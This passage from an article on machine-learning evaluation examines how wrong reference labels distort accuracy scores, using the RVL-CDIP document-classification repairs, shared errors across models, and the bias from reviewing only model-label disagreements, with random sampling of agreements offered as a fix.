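| Correct the test labels only | 36,446 | 94.6% |
| Correct the test and training labels | 36,446 | 97.5% |
| Remove test pages with a copy in training | 25,923 | 93.0% |
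| Erase the stamps in training and testing | 40,000 | 94.4% |
| All three repairs | 23,132 | 96.5% |

Comparing the second and third rows best isolates the effect of the training labels, because both rows use the same test pages and test labels. Training on corrected labels added 2 to 3 points for every model the auditors retrained. The difference between the first and third rows also reflects a change in the test pages, because the corrected test set leaves out about 3,550 pages that had no single clear label.

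With all three repairs, the retrained models scored only 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than at the start, because removing the duplicates and stamps lowers accuracy. The effects of the separate repairs also don't sum to the combined effect. For LayoutLMv3, they sum to a gain of 0.5 points, but the combined gain was 1.7. Much of this difference arises because the pages without duplicates have more wrong labels, so some of the accuracy loss that seems to come from removing duplicates is due to label error.

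Donut and LayoutLMv3 scored highest on the original labels. They were also the only models whose scores fell when the auditors corrected the test labels without retraining the models, because part of their lead had come from reproducing mistakes in the original labels.

Errors in the training labels harmed the models more than the original test set could show. On 1,002 mostly newer documents from other sources, retraining on corrected labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy from 83.7% to 97.2%. Nearly all of this gain came from handwritten pages, less than a third of which the model had recognised before. The seven image classifiers gained 10 to 15.7 percentage points. The research group that corrected the training labels also labelled these documents by its own criteria, which may favour models trained on its corrections, but it included only unambiguous examples.

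### Errors that several models share

When several models fail on the same item, their failures can look like evidence that the item is ambiguous. In *LR-Robot*, Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models sort the abstracts of 417 finance papers by underlying asset, type of option and type of pricing model, running each model three times. The failures clustered on the same papers whichever model was used, and the researchers attribute this to "inherent ambiguity in the abstracts".

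Wrong reference labels would produce the same cluster. If none of the 417 papers were ambiguous, 21 had a wrong label, and each of the five models were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all five would contradict the label on about 16 of the 21 mislabelled papers ($0.95^5 \approx 0.77$). They would almost never all fail on a correctly labelled paper ($0.05^5$ is about three in ten million), so virtually every shared failure would be a label error. In their error analysis, Wei and colleagues report no second check of the labels on the papers where the models failed together.

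Their other results suggest that the models also shared weaknesses. A simple keyword search identified the type of option better than any of the five models, with an average F1 of 0.925 against 0.900 for the best model. So at least some of the abstracts that a model misclassified must have contained enough information to recover the label. For the type of pricing model, asking for one of 33 narrow categories and then converting the answer to one of eight broad ones raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.12 for all five models. The abstracts and labels were the same, so part of the difficulty came from how the question was asked. Some of the abstracts may well be ambiguous, but we can't tell how many from the shared failures.

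In Guo's ImageNet study, most of the images that every classifier missed had wrong labels. Telling wrong labels from ambiguous images and shared model weaknesses would require independent annotators to relabel these images without seeing the original labels or the models' answers. If the annotators disagree with each other, that is evidence of ambiguity. If they agree with the models, the original label is probably wrong, and if they agree with the original label, the models share a weakness.

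People and models also tend to err on similar items. In *Coding Text Answers to Open-ended Questions*, He and Schonlau (2021) compared two human coders with two statistical classifiers on three sets of survey answers. They sorted the answers by how likely the classifiers were to get them wrong, divided them into about 30 groups, and computed each person's and each classifier's error rate in every group. Error rates correlated at 0.31 to 0.89 between a person and a classifier, similar to the 0.29 to 0.65 between the two people. The correlation between the two classifiers was 0.95 or more.

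The method probably exaggerates the similarity between people and classifiers. Averages over groups of about 20 answers correlate more strongly than single answers would, and the answers were grouped by how difficult they were for the classifiers rather than for the people. The reference codes also came from the same two people, with a third opinion only where they differed, so a mistake they both made could never be counted as a mistake.

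One of the answers also shows why an error shared by two classifiers is weak evidence of ambiguity. Asked what a patient should do when the next appointment is later than the doctor wanted, someone wrote "stay home". Both human coders labeled this counterproductive. Both classifiers assigned "passive", their default for answers of that length, because neither word had appeared in training. The answer was clear, but the classifiers got it wrong because training data was scarce.

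Khan and Misri found a similar overlap with labels written by language models. Of their classifier's mistakes, 11% were on the 3.5% of test examples whose label a second model disputed. This works out to the classifier contradicting the reference label on roughly 40% of the disputed examples but only 12% of the others. It matched the remaining disputed labels, about 60%, which is less surprising because its training labels came from the same source. The other 89% of its mistakes were on examples where both labellers agreed, so disputed labels explain only a small part of its error.

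### Correcting only the disagreements

A common way to clean a test set is to review the items where the model and the label disagree, correct the wrong labels, and score the model again. This overstates the model's accuracy.

In the invented example, reviewers read the 100 disagreements and find that the label is wrong in 40 and the classifier in 60. They correct the 40 labels and report an error rate of 6%. But the classifier and the label are both wrong on 30 of the 900 messages that nobody reviewed. The true error rate is therefore 9%, which is closer to the original 10% than to the corrected 6%.

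In the notation above, if the reviewers make no mistakes, the corrected score overstates accuracy by exactly $h$, the share of items on which the model and the label are both wrong. Under independence $h = e\rho$, which is usually small, but $h$ can be large when a model has learned the annotators' mistakes. By the estimate above, someone who reviewed every disagreement between LayoutLMv3 and the RVL-CDIP test labels would see about 1,090 of the 4,700 or so bad or doubtful labels. The other 3,600 would go unreviewed, and the model's predictions on those items would still count as correct.

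The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Correcting disagreements between noisy human-annotated data and predictions* simulates two coders, each right 80% of the time, who label 100 items, and a third who settles their disagreements. A model that is right 76% of the time then labels the same items. In that run, the model's true recall was 0.77, but its recall measured against the coders' labels was only 0.63. Replacing the coders' labels with the true ones wherever the model disagreed raised measured recall to 0.79, and using a fourth fallible coder's labels instead raised it to 0.80. For a slightly better model, correction with the true labels brought measured recall to its true value of 0.81.

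This is a single run with 31 positive items, so one item moves recall by about 3 points, and the overstatement could be chance. Accuracy figures calculated from the simulation's assumptions are more reliable. The combined labels are wrong 10.4% of the time, so a model with a true accuracy of 76% should score 70.6% before correction. If the labels it disagrees with are replaced with the true ones, it should score 78.5%. If a fourth coder reviews them instead, it should score 81.2%. A fallible reviewer adds to the bias because most of the disagreements are model errors, and each one the reviewer misjudges is counted as a correct prediction.

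In discrepant resolution, also called discrepancy analysis, medical researchers compare a new test with an imperfect older one and give a further test only to patients whose results conflict. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (2019), a review of ways to evaluate tests without a perfect standard, says that experts typically advise against this practice because it produces biased estimates. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives it special attention among common inappropriate practices.

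Correcting test labels can distort a comparison between two models if reviewers check only the labels that model A disputes. Model A then gets credit wherever it was right and the label was wrong, but model B gets none where it alone disputed a wrong label. Reviewing every item on which either model disagrees with the label removes this advantage, though wrong labels that both models agree with remain uncorrected.

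The repair is to review a random sample of the agreements as well. In the invented example, reviewers could read 300 of the 900 agreements. If they find 10 on which the label and the classifier are both wrong, the estimated total is

$$900 \times \frac{10}{300} = 30,$$

and the estimated error rate is $(60 + 30)/1{,}000 = 9\%$. The 95% margin on the 30 is about 15 messages, so the error rate is probably between 7.5% and 10.5%. If the reviewers find no shared mistakes in the 300, there are probably fewer than eight in the whole 900.

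When threats are rare, most of a random sample will be harmless messages labelled as harmless, so it is better to sample messages with each label separately and scale each result to the size of its group.
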